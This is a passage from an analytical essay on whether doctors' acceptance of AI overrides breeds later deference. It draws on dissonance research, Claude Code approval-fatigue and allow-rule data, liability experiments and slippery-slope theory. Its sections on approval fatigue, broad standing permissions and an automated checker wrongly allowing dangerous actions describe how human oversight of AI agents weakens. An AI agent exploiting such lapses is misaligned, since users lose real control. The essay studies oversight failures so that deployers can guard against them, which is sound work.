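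This makes it somewhat less likely that an acceptance must be voluntary to affect later decisions. But clicking "accept" is different from writing an essay in favor of the AI's plan. The two are more alike if the hospital makes the doctor record her reasons for accepting, or if she has to explain the new plan to the patient.

Other studies of dissonance have people choose between two things they like about equally. Afterwards, people usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if choosing had changed their preferences. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that ratings can shift this way even if preferences stay the same.

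Suppose someone hurriedly rates two posters 5 out of 10, although her true ratings would be 6 and 4. She chooses the one she prefers, then rates them again more carefully, at 6 and 4. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, but her choice only revealed a preference she already had. Researchers can check for this with a second group that rates the posters twice before choosing. If the gap between the item they later choose and the one they reject grows just as much, choosing cannot be the cause. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* used the essay data from Vaidis and colleagues instead because of doubts about the older procedure.

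Researchers can easily make the same mistake with AI overrides. Two doctors might both rate their trust in the software at 70, although on reflection one would say 75 and the other 65. The more trusting doctor accepts an override and the other refuses. If they then rate their trust at 75 and 65, accepting will seem to have raised trust and refusing to have lowered it, even though neither doctor's opinion has changed. Measuring trust beforehand therefore does not fully account for differences between people.

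### From favors to judgments

A favor has no correct answer, but a doctor usually accepts an override because she thinks the AI may be right. If the AI points out an abnormal blood test that she missed, she can explain her decision by the test and doesn't need to conclude anything about herself. This should weaken the self-perception effect. If the AI gives no reasons, she has less to explain her decision with, so she may be more likely to conclude that she trusts it.

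The wish to be consistent also gives a doctor a reason to refuse the AI's first override. By the time the software contradicts her, she already has a plan and may have told the patient about it, so accepting the override means abandoning that plan. If she refuses, the same wish gives her a reason to refuse again. The rock-paper-scissors players likewise repeated refusals about as often as acceptances.

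People may also resent being overruled more than being asked for a favor, because contradicting advice implies that they were wrong and a request doesn't. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, people who thought highly of their own financial skills accepted later advice less often when the AI had contradicted them more. Experienced doctors may be more like these participants than like the people who answered questions about soap.

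The main reason to expect some effect is that doctors start using new software before they have a firm opinion of it, when self-perception should matter most. But Jones and colleagues found no sign of an effect in an indirect test that gave participants no feedback.

### How large the effect could be

No one has measured this effect for AI overrides, but the essay experiment allows a rough estimate. The final attitudes of students who wrote the essay differed by 0.26 standard deviations from those of students who wrote about other policies. Suppose accepting an override improves a doctor's attitude toward the AI by the same amount. If her decisions followed her attitude exactly and she would otherwise accept half of all overrides, she would accept about 60%.

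Decisions follow attitudes more loosely than that. The correlation between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI and their behavior is 0.425. If attitudes and decisions were linked only that strongly, her acceptance rate would rise from 50% to about 54%.

A carry-over effect of 4 to 10 percentage points therefore seems plausible from this route, but it could be zero or negative for confident doctors who dislike being contradicted. Learning can have a much larger effect. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback accepted bad advice 46 percentage points more often from an LLM with a perfect record than from one that had always been wrong.

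The estimate could be too low for a single dramatic case. If people justify their choices more when the stakes are higher, a doctor who gave up her plan for a dying patient might change her view of the AI far more than a student changes her view of tuition fees. But the essay experiment casts doubt on that mechanism, and Adam and colleagues cite research in which consistency was especially common when people were not very involved in the decision.

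An effect at the lower end would be very hard to detect. If preselecting an answer changed first acceptances by 40 percentage points, as in the experiment proposed earlier, a carry-over effect of 4 points would change second acceptances by only 1.6 points. Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

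## How repeated approval becomes habit and standing permission

An accepted override can affect later cases without changing anyone's opinion of the AI. A person who has approved dozens of requests may stop reading them, which weakens the human check. If the person instead grants a standing permission by telling the software not to ask again, the requests it covers go through with no human check until somebody changes the setting.

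The best evidence on both habit and standing permission comes from programmers. Claude Code, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, its default setting required users to approve these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

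### Fewer catches in longer sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

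This fall in the catch rate looks like habit, but Anthropic does not say whether it set the length of each session or let testers work at their own pace. If testers chose their pace, careful readers would have got through fewer requests, so those who reached the later requests would have been mostly careless. Suppose 17% of testers always catch a dangerous command and the rest never do. If the careless testers were about four times as likely as the careful ones to reach 50 requests, the catch rate at that point would be 5%, even though nobody's attention had slipped. Such a large imbalance seems unlikely, so habit probably explains some of the fall, though perhaps not all.

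Testers may also have relaxed because of what they learned. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one command in ten to be dangerous, with S = 10. After she sees 50 harmless commands, her estimate of the chance that the next one is dangerous falls to 1 in 60 under the Beta-Bernoulli rule. Reading less carefully is then partly reasonable, because each check is less likely to find anything, although a dangerous command would still do just as much harm.

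Even if approving requests caused the whole 12-point decline over 50 requests, each approval lowered the detection rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average. Most testers missed the command even early on, when 17% caught it. If that rate had held throughout, about 870 testers would still have missed the command, compared with the 910 who did. Some may have brought the habit from other software, but a long run of approvals within the session can account for only a small part of the failures.

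Testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, and the case for that change is stronger if people review requests badly.

### Approving a command and giving up a view

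Programmers often have no opinion about a command before they approve it, so most of these approvals are not accepted overrides. Users seem to respond differently when they do have a view. By August 2026, they were approving 97% of individual requests but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. People who approve commands without much thought may therefore still defend their own ideas about how to do the work.

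A survey of 65 radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found a similar difference. Thirty-three said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey measured stated trust, and the radiologists may have relied on the AI more than they admitted. Still, many recorded approvals would be weak evidence that a radiologist would give up her own diagnosis.

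### Telling the software not to ask

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let any command matching a pattern run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

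Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has one this broad. Otherwise, about half do.

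Clicking "don't ask again" grants a standing permission, which is designed to extend one approval to all later requests of that kind, whether or not the user's beliefs or habits change. The first approval could therefore have a much larger effect this way than through habit or a wish to be consistent. But granting a standing permission is a separate decision, and a user who only approves the command will still be asked about the next one.

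The effect of a standing permission depends on what the user would have done without it. If she would have approved 97% of the later requests anyway, it changes only three decisions in every hundred. Those three may be the most important, but people are poor at spotting them. At the testers' average rate, people would have approved about 86 of every hundred dangerous commands, so removing the approval requests would let through about 14 more. A standing permission to carry out plans would change far more decisions, because users reject so many plans.

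The risk also depends on how broad the permission is. A programmer who approves one harmless Python program and then allows all Python programs has also permitted a later one that deletes her files. A narrow rule, such as one that lets a tool format code, is much less risky. It would also spare her some routine requests, which might improve her checking if the number of requests is what wears her out.

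Software can also extend an approval to later actions when the user never saved it as a standing permission. In Claude Code's newer mode, an automated checker reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the checker had wrongly allowed and found that it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and Anthropic's engineers comment that "one approval isn't a pattern". The first approval affected the later decision in these cases, even though the user may have had no habit of approving and no wish to be consistent.

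### Less oversight or different oversight

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

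Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise the AI as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the AI work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The figures could also mean that people supervise the AI less as they get used to it.

The rise in interruptions is modest evidence for Anthropic's view. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because the assistant was slow or doing too much, or because they already had what they needed. If that share was the same for new and experienced users, new users corrected the assistant or gave it context in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. An interruption may also come too late to prevent an irreversible action. But approval requests that people grant 97% of the time may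 not prevent many such actions either, so a user who gives them up and watches the results instead might lose little protection. Researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through to decide between the two interpretations.

Other figures from the study fit less well with the idea that people move their oversight to where it is most useful. Among developers who built their own tools on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some human oversight. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws, only 67% did. Complex tasks may have too many steps for a person to approve each one, but mistakes in them can be harder to notice.

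Differences between users could explain some of the change with experience. Users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the assistant enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. In an account reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributes the shift to "a steady accumulation of trust". It also acknowledges that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have taken time to find the settings that suited them.

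### Experts who accepted less

Repeated advice can also make people refuse it more often. Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions measured how often people accepted an AI's advice when their own first choice was bad and accepting would have helped them. Among people who rated their own skills highly and received advice every time, acceptance fell from 56.7% in the early decisions to 41.4% later. Among similar people whose AI sometimes gave no advice, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The fall in the first group rests on a small number of decisions and could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

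The cause of the decline is also unclear. Resentment at being contradicted does not seem to explain it, because people who had been contradicted more often were no less likely to accept the later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues blame the effort of weighing advice, but by their own estimate this accounts for only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points separating the two groups in the final decisions.

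Repetition seems to have opposite effects in the financial experiment and in Claude Code, perhaps partly because people who are tired of deciding choose whatever takes the least effort. In the experiment, that was refusing the advice, since the final screen already contained the participant's own choice and she could leave it unchanged. A Claude Code user has to respond before the work can continue, and approving is the quickest way to resume it.

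Effort could also explain the high refusal rates for medication alerts, if clinicians find it easier to dismiss an alert than to change a prescription. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found the AI's input so demanding that they stopped using it in their final judgments. None of these studies varied how much effort each response took, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, a hospital could make its doctors more compliant or more dismissive over time by changing which response takes fewer clicks.

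### When the institution sets the default

Some institutions already make it easier to accept an AI recommendation than to reject one. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on and how. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, and its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials refer to recommendations about deportations and bail conditions. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

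The Home Office disputes that the tool makes the decisions. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the department says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. Privacy International does not report how often officials accept, so it has identified an incentive without measuring its effect. Asking staff to explain rejections can also be useful, because their reasons can show where the tool goes wrong. But an office that asks only about rejections will learn much less about mistaken acceptances.

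An institution can also turn some people's approvals into a permission for others. When Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would use the automated checker by default, it cited the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. Someone who started using Claude Code afterwards would therefore begin with a standing permission based partly on earlier users' approvals. Garner Health, a company that uses Claude Code, made the same mode the default for all 550 of its employees, a decision that had little to do with their own first approvals.

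The sepsis protocol that the Nevada nurse Adam Hart refused to follow worked in much the same way. Some nurses may not be able to refuse. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing that he had heard from nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission. For these nurses, the hospital's decision to adopt the software matters more than anything they learned from following it.

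### Who takes the blame

A doctor may also accept an override because refusing could count against her in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in one of two invented cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly 75% of the jurors sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and just over 56% when the case did not mention AI.

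With about 130 people in each group, the difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, but the increase to nearly 75% is too large to be. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, for example, it lowered the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

A follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors tested whether the radiologist's working method affected how they judged her. The AI had flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after. To identify accepted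 overrides, researchers need doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. This record might therefore also protect a doctor who refuses an override.

Both experiments involved a doctor who rejected correct advice. Grayson Baird, who worked on both, argues that radiologists have reason to agree with the AI because jurors will hold a mistaken disagreement against them, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. A false alarm is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed bleed, so the legal pressure to agree is probably strongest when the AI recommends the more cautious course.

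*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which neither choice was obviously the cautious one. A cancer patient was harmed after a doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

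| Raters | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US laypeople | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German laypeople | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among US laypeople, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The German results show a difference in the same direction, but it is clear only among laypeople for the standard dose and among physicians for the nonstandard dose. The physicians' views are especially relevant in Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

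These ratings imply that a doctor faces pressure to accept some overrides but not others. If she plans a nonstandard dose and the AI recommends the standard one, she will look more reasonable if she accepts the recommendation (5.45 compared with 4.74 among US laypeople). If she plans the standard dose and the AI recommends a different one, accepting makes no clear difference (5.16 and 5.03). Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had used the same scenario with 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans several years later. In all these experiments, however, people judged a short written case alone, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors.

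Fear of liability would create a carry-over effect only if earlier acceptances changed what others regard as normal practice, so that a later refusal looked more like a lapse. Otherwise, a radiologist would have the same reason to agree with the AI on her first day as after a hundred acceptances. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the hospital used its AI routinely but did not compare this with a hospital where the AI was new, so their experiment cannot show whether routine acceptance makes a refusal look worse.

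Assemblymember Ortega, who introduced California's AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers risk blame if they follow an AI that is wrong and retaliation if they override it. The bill would have banned employers from retaliating in either case, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the AI. Associations of physicians and hospitals opposed it. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which Senator Markey introduced with Senator Blumenthal, also aims to protect health professionals who override AI.

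Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the bill would have required the Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The same day, he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs their decisions. A California doctor who refuses an override can therefore appeal to her right to use her own judgment, but she lacks the specific protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have given her.

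## When a slippery-slope argument is sound

A hospital safety officer worried about these routes might urge doctors to refuse the software's first override, even when it is probably right about the patient, because she thinks accepting it would make later, more dangerous acceptances more likely. To judge whether this is a good reason, she needs to know how much more likely they become and what the hospital would lose by refusing.

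*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), a study of such arguments in law and politics, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which a person may like, ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which she opposes. A need not logically require B or be a smaller version of it. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) proposes a narrower definition, under which the first step must commit a person to the later ones or leave her unable to oppose them rationally. By that standard, accepted overrides would rarely start a slope, because a doctor who admits one patient on the software's advice can reject its advice about the next without being inconsistent. The broader definition suits the safety officer better, since she wants to prevent the harm however it comes about.

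### Weighing the first step

On Volokh's definition, she has to consider how good A is, how bad B is, and how far A raises the chance of B. She should reject A only if

benefit of A < [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × loss from B.

Suppose accepting the first override has an expected benefit of 10 units, on whatever scale the hospital uses, and B would do 1,000 units of harm. She should then refuse the override only if accepting it raises the chance of B by more than one percentage point. A good step can therefore be worth rejecting even if B will probably never happen. But the threshold rises with the benefit. If accepting the override had an expected benefit of 1,000 units, no increase in the chance of B could justify refusing it.

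A common error is to count the whole probability of B instead of the increase. Suppose the hospital has a 30% chance of automating its discharge decisions within five years if doctors accept the first override, and a 29.5% chance if they refuse it, because managers want automation anyway. Accepting adds only half a percentage point, which multiplied by 1,000 gives an expected loss of 5, less than the benefit of accepting. Multiplying the whole 30% by 1,000 gives an expected loss of 300, which wrongly makes refusing look obviously right. Volokh notes that England, New York City and Australia all confiscated guns after registering them, but that nobody can be sure registration helped cause the confiscations.

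Another error is to assume that a chain of steps is likely because each step is likely. The safety officer might predict that the doctor's colleagues will copy her, that the department will stop recording its own diagnoses, that the hospital will extend the software to discharges, that the hospital will then automate discharges, and that a patient will die of a mistake nobody catches. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole chain to be 80% likely, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

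Extra detail can make such a chain sound more convincing even though every added step makes it less probable. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies of who engages in slippery-slope thinking and why. According to PsyPost, in one of them conservatives rated the arguments as more logical only when the intermediate steps were included. Spelling out the steps can still be useful, because it lets a listener check each one. Even at a 33% chance, the chain would have an expected loss of 330, much more than the benefit of 10, if it could not start without the first acceptance.

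People respond to both probability and loss. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave 60 psychology students arguments about identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper distribution and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. Students found the arguments more convincing when the text described a likely way for A to lead to B, and when B was worse. If they had multiplied the two, as the formula requires, the severity of B should have mattered more when B was likely. The experiment did not clearly show this, though the researchers report finding it in later work. They also did not vary how likely B was without A, so the results cannot show whether people mistakenly count B's whole probability instead of only the increase A causes.

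### Routes from one override to the next

Several of the mechanisms Volokh describes work without anyone changing their mind. In one of his examples, a city votes on street cameras. Among the voters, 20% oppose all cameras, 20% want plain cameras, and 60% want cameras with face recognition, but 30% of each group that wants cameras think they cost too much. At first, face recognition would get 42% of the vote and plain cameras 56%, so plain cameras pass. Once the city has paid for them, nobody objects to the cost, and face recognition gets 60%. Some voters who wanted only plain cameras have therefore helped to bring in face recognition, the outcome they most opposed.

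A hospital that connects software to its records so that the software can challenge discharge plans has already paid much of the cost of letting it order drugs. A doctor who accepts one override lowers that cost very little. This kind of slippery slope therefore depends more on what the hospital builds to make overrides possible than on any single acceptance.

A rule can also create support for a stricter rule. Volokh imagines voters who would prefer marijuana to be legal but, once it is banned, would rather have the ban strictly enforced than see people flout it. Similarly, managers might not want a rule that nurses must follow an AI's sepsis alerts, but if the rule is adopted and nurses start ignoring it, the same managers might support making nurses justify every refusal.

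The balance of opinion in a group can shift because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. In another of Volokh's examples, half the public owns guns, and 20% of owners support a handgun ban, compared with 75% of non-owners. Overall support is 47.5%. If an expensive training requirement reduces owners to 40% of the public, support rises to 53%. Support for deferring to an AI could rise the same way in a hospital that responds to accepted overrides by replacing senior doctors with junior ones who have always worked with the software.

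Other mechanisms change what people think. Many people take the existence of a rule as evidence that it is right, which is sensible if the institution behind it is usually right. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when people have no firm views, trust the institution and find the question too complex to settle themselves. Many newly hired doctors are in this position when they face unfamiliar software. If the hospital already lets the software overrule discharge plans, a new doctor may defer to it before she has accepted any overrides herself.

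A proposal can also seem moderate next to a more extreme one. Volokh cites an experiment in which 50% of people chose the better of two cameras, but 72% chose that camera when the researchers added an even better one. Once software can overrule doctors on admissions, letting it also choose treatments may look like a compromise between the current system and full automation.

People may also credit A with improvements it did not cause. If a hospital hires more nurses in the year its doctors begin to accept overrides, and fewer patients die, people may credit the software. Volokh thinks this is more likely when the people who evaluate a change also backed it, and when its benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks.

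Some steps are too small to attract attention. A clinical committee might spend a whole meeting on a proposal to let software set every drug dose, but approve without discussion twelve updates that each add one drug. Volokh points out that busy people have good reason not to investigate small changes, so a series of them can go further than anyone would have agreed to at once.

Volokh explains political momentum in a similar way. Legislators can't be sure how powerful a movement is, so when it wins they conclude that it is strong and become less willing to oppose it. If a hospital follows the software's advice over a senior surgeon's, junior colleagues may conclude that management supports the software and stop objecting, whatever they think of its accuracy. Volokh therefore thinks it reasonable to distrust small proposals from groups known to want larger ones, although he admits that this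 could make debate more hostile. By the same reasoning, a hospital should be warier of a first override by software whose vendor advertises fully automated wards.

A single accepted override could matter most as a precedent, because colleagues may interpret it more broadly than the doctor intended. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will think they justify photographing lawbreakers, and others will think they justify recording everyone in public. Similarly, a doctor may accept the software's advice to admit a patient because admission is the cautious choice. If her colleagues remember only that the software's override was right, they may treat the case as a reason to accept its advice to discharge patients.

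Volokh illustrates these mechanisms with hypothetical cases and says they still need empirical research. A long list of possible routes is not evidence that any of them will be followed. He lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation and considers only two of them fairly plausible.

### How rules wear away

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, focus on slopes where people must justify their decisions. People justify decisions by rules, rules by theories about their purpose, and theories by broad assumptions shared by a profession. Reasoning can slide at any of these levels.

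Suppose that cases are scored from 1, where a doctor should clearly follow the software, to 0, where she clearly should not, and that the hospital treats two cases as alike if their scores differ by less than 0.1. A doctor accepts an override in a case at 0.95. The next case, at 0.90, is similar, so she accepts again, then again at 0.85, and eventually at 0.10. Each comparison seemed reasonable, but the last case is very different from the first. Rizzo and Whitman add that the slide can also run in the other direction. A doctor who starts by refusing an override at 0.05 could end up refusing one at 0.90.

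Corner and colleagues found a small slide of this kind in a second experiment. Students learned that some parts of Finland qualified for protection because they had unusually many large animal species. One group learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and another group learned that an area with 218 had. Asked about another area with 179 species, 11 of 15 students in the first group thought it should qualify, compared with none of 15 in the second. Thirty other students rated how convincing they found the argument that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. The average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218.

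*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) confirmed that people find these arguments stronger when the first and last cases are more alike. If doctors classify overrides as the students classified land, accepting an override in a borderline case should widen the range they accept more than accepting one in a clear case would. But this is evidence for short slides between similar cases. The safety officer is worried about a slide from cautious advice in an ordinary case to risky advice in a dangerous one, which would take many steps.

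The hospital could try to stop the slide with a rule that doctors may accept overrides only when the software reports at least 90% confidence. Someone will eventually ask why 89% is not enough, and Rizzo and Whitman warn that the rule itself can then change in small steps. The hospital could instead appeal to the rule's purpose and tell doctors to follow the software whenever it is more accurate than they are. That standard is clear in theory, but a hospital cannot apply it without measuring accuracy for each type of case. Rizzo and Whitman call this problem "empirical vagueness", and they expect people in this position to fall back on the same kind of comparison with earlier cases that started the slide.

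Exceptions can also lead to more exceptions. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who would like to spare sympathetic people from a harsh rule but worry about their reputations. At first only the most compassionate judge makes an exception, but she gives the others a precedent to cite, so they risk less by following her. Suppose a hospital requires a second doctor to approve every accepted override. One busy night, a doctor skips this step for a patient who cannot wait, and the next doctor to skip it can cite that case. The hospital may end up with less checking than anyone would have been willing to propose at the start. Most of its doctors may even think there is too little checking, because each gains from her own shortcuts while all of them share the harm.

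### Whether people can stop later

People who accept A now cannot always count on B being refused later, even if B is bad. Volokh argues that the people who decide about B may not be those who decided about A, or may not agree with them. Rizzo and Whitman add that even the same people may face different incentives by then. For example, once a department has stopped employing a second doctor to read its scans, disagreeing with the software may mean keeping every patient waiting.

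Critics also say that a sensible person would count the expected harm of B against A from the beginning, which would make a separate slippery-slope argument unnecessary. Rizzo and Whitman largely accept this, but reply that people often overlook such harms until someone points them out. According to *Slippery Slopes in Paternalist Policymaking*, a policy can expand from A to B even if policymakers are fully rational, though the risk is greater if they are not.

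People cannot always solve the problem by promising now to stop at A. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) gives an example that applies equally well to a hospital committee with three groups of equal size. The committee is deciding whether to let software overrule doctors on admissions. If it does, there is a 50% chance that extending the system to discharges will prove feasible, in which case the committee will vote on that too. The table shows how much each group gains or loses.

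| Group | No change | Admissions only | Admissions and discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Enthusiasts | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Skeptics | 0 | −2 | 1 |

If the extension is feasible, the enthusiasts and skeptics will vote for it. The moderates and skeptics therefore each expect an average of −0.5 from taking the first step, so together they block it, even though the moderates and enthusiasts would both prefer admissions only to no change. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency".

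The moderates could propose a binding promise never to extend the system, which the enthusiasts would prefer to no change. But the skeptics could offer the enthusiasts a different promise, to extend it whenever that is feasible. This would give the enthusiasts an average of 2.5 instead of 2, and the skeptics −0.5 instead of −2. The moderates could remind the skeptics that they would both be better off with no change, and the cycle would start again. Roessler and colleagues proved that when simple majorities decide everything, any promise that a majority prefers to the outcome without promises is part of such a cycle. A promise is more likely to help if different people, or a different voting rule, control it.

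The objection is stronger for one doctor deciding alone, because she makes both decisions. If accepting once raises her later acceptance rate by only 4 to 10 percentage points, the range estimated earlier for the effect of wanting to be consistent, she will do what she would have done anyway in at least 90% of later cases.

### Telling learning from slipping

When good evidence leads people from one step to the next, the result may not be a slippery slope. In *The Politics of the Slippery Slope*, Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt (2025) model how experience of one reform changes support for the next. Citizens in the model vote on public spending, and many undervalue public programs. After living with a moderate reform, they learn what it is worth, and some then support a larger one. Doctors who start out too skeptical of good software could likewise learn its value from experience and accept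 more overrides, which would benefit patients.

The model also shows why people might try to control what others learn. *The Slippery Slope*, a summary of the research, explains that well-informed wealthy voters may support a watered-down reform so that it does not build support for a bigger one. Voters who wrongly think the reform is worthless may push for an exaggerated version, expecting it to disappoint everyone and be repealed. When many people plan ahead like this, there may be no policy that a stable majority supports. In a hospital, an opponent of the software might back a trial too small to show that it works, or a rollout so broad that it is bound to go wrong. The first accepted overrides would then be weak evidence of how good the software is.

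Volokh observes that what some people call learning, others call desensitization. He would support a first step, A, despite opposing a later step, B, only if he had some reason to doubt his view of B and expected that any experience that persuaded others would persuade him too. In a dispute about abortion or guns, people may never agree on whether a change of view is learning or desensitization. A hospital using medical software can at least compare how often doctors accept the software's advice with how often that advice is right. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% after doctors see that the software was right in 19 of 20 disagreements, they have probably learned something. The same rise would be hard to justify if they never found out who was right, or if it occurred on a task the software had never done before.

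A slippery slope can end in a decision that is well-founded when it is made. Suppose a hospital dismisses its best radiologists because software now reads the scans. The remaining doctors may be right to defer to the software, since they read scans less well than the radiologists who left. Rizzo and Whitman point out that someone can object to this outcome because of the circumstances that made deference right, without thinking the decision to defer was mistaken.

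### When extra acceptances do more harm than good

Refusing the first override can also start a slippery slope, because one refusal may lead to more, and a doctor who keeps refusing good advice harms her patients. A carry-over effect is therefore a reason to refuse only if the extra acceptances it causes do more harm than good.

Suppose that in later high-stakes cases, such as those where the software recommends discharge, wrongly accepting its advice does 1,000 units of harm and wrongly refusing it does 100. Suppose also that the first acceptance makes the doctor more likely to accept good and bad advice by the same amount. If the software is right in 85% of the cases where it contradicts her, each extra acceptance adds an average of 0.15 × 1,000 − 0.85 × 100 = 65 units of harm. If it is right in 95% of them, each extra acceptance reduces harm by an average of 45 units. The break-even point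 is about 91%, but it would be 50% if both mistakes were equally harmful.

The next table shows how many later cases would cancel out a benefit of 10 from the first acceptance if accepting once raises the chance of accepting again by 4 or 10 percentage points.

| How often the software is right when it contradicts her | Average effect of one extra acceptance | Cases needed (4 points) | Cases needed (10 points) |
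|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −120 | 3 | 1 |
| 85% | −65 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | −10 | 25 | 10 |
| 95% | +45 | Never | Never |

For a single doctor, the argument for refusing a first override that is probably right holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Accepting it must make her more likely to accept later overrides than the software's record justifies, and this effect must last until the dangerous cases arrive, which may take years. In those cases, the software must be wrong often enough, or its mistakes serious enough, that the extra acceptances do more harm than good. That net harm must also outweigh what the first patient would lose if the doctor refused. If the expected benefit of the first acceptance were ten times as large, it would take about ten times as many later cases to cancel it out.

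The conditions are easier to meet if the first acceptance makes a hospital-wide rule more likely. Suppose the rule would require doctors to follow the software in their next 100 high-stakes disagreements with it, and that they would otherwise accept half of its advice. If the software is right 85% of the time, the 50 extra acceptances would cause a total loss of 3,250. Accepting a first override with a benefit of 10 would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of the rule by more than about 0.3 percentage points. An increase that small would be almost impossible to detect, so the safety officer could not prove that it had happened or rule it out.

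## Whether deployment rules should treat the first high-stakes acceptance as special

A hospital could require an extra step, such as a second opinion, when a doctor first accepts a high-stakes override from the software. This can guard against growing deference without telling doctors to refuse good advice. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how the first acceptance differs from later ones.

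### Stakes, thin evidence and carry-over

People may want special rules for a first high-stakes acceptance for three reasons: a mistake could kill the patient, it may not yet be clear how well the software does in this kind of case, and accepting this override might lead to more acceptances later.

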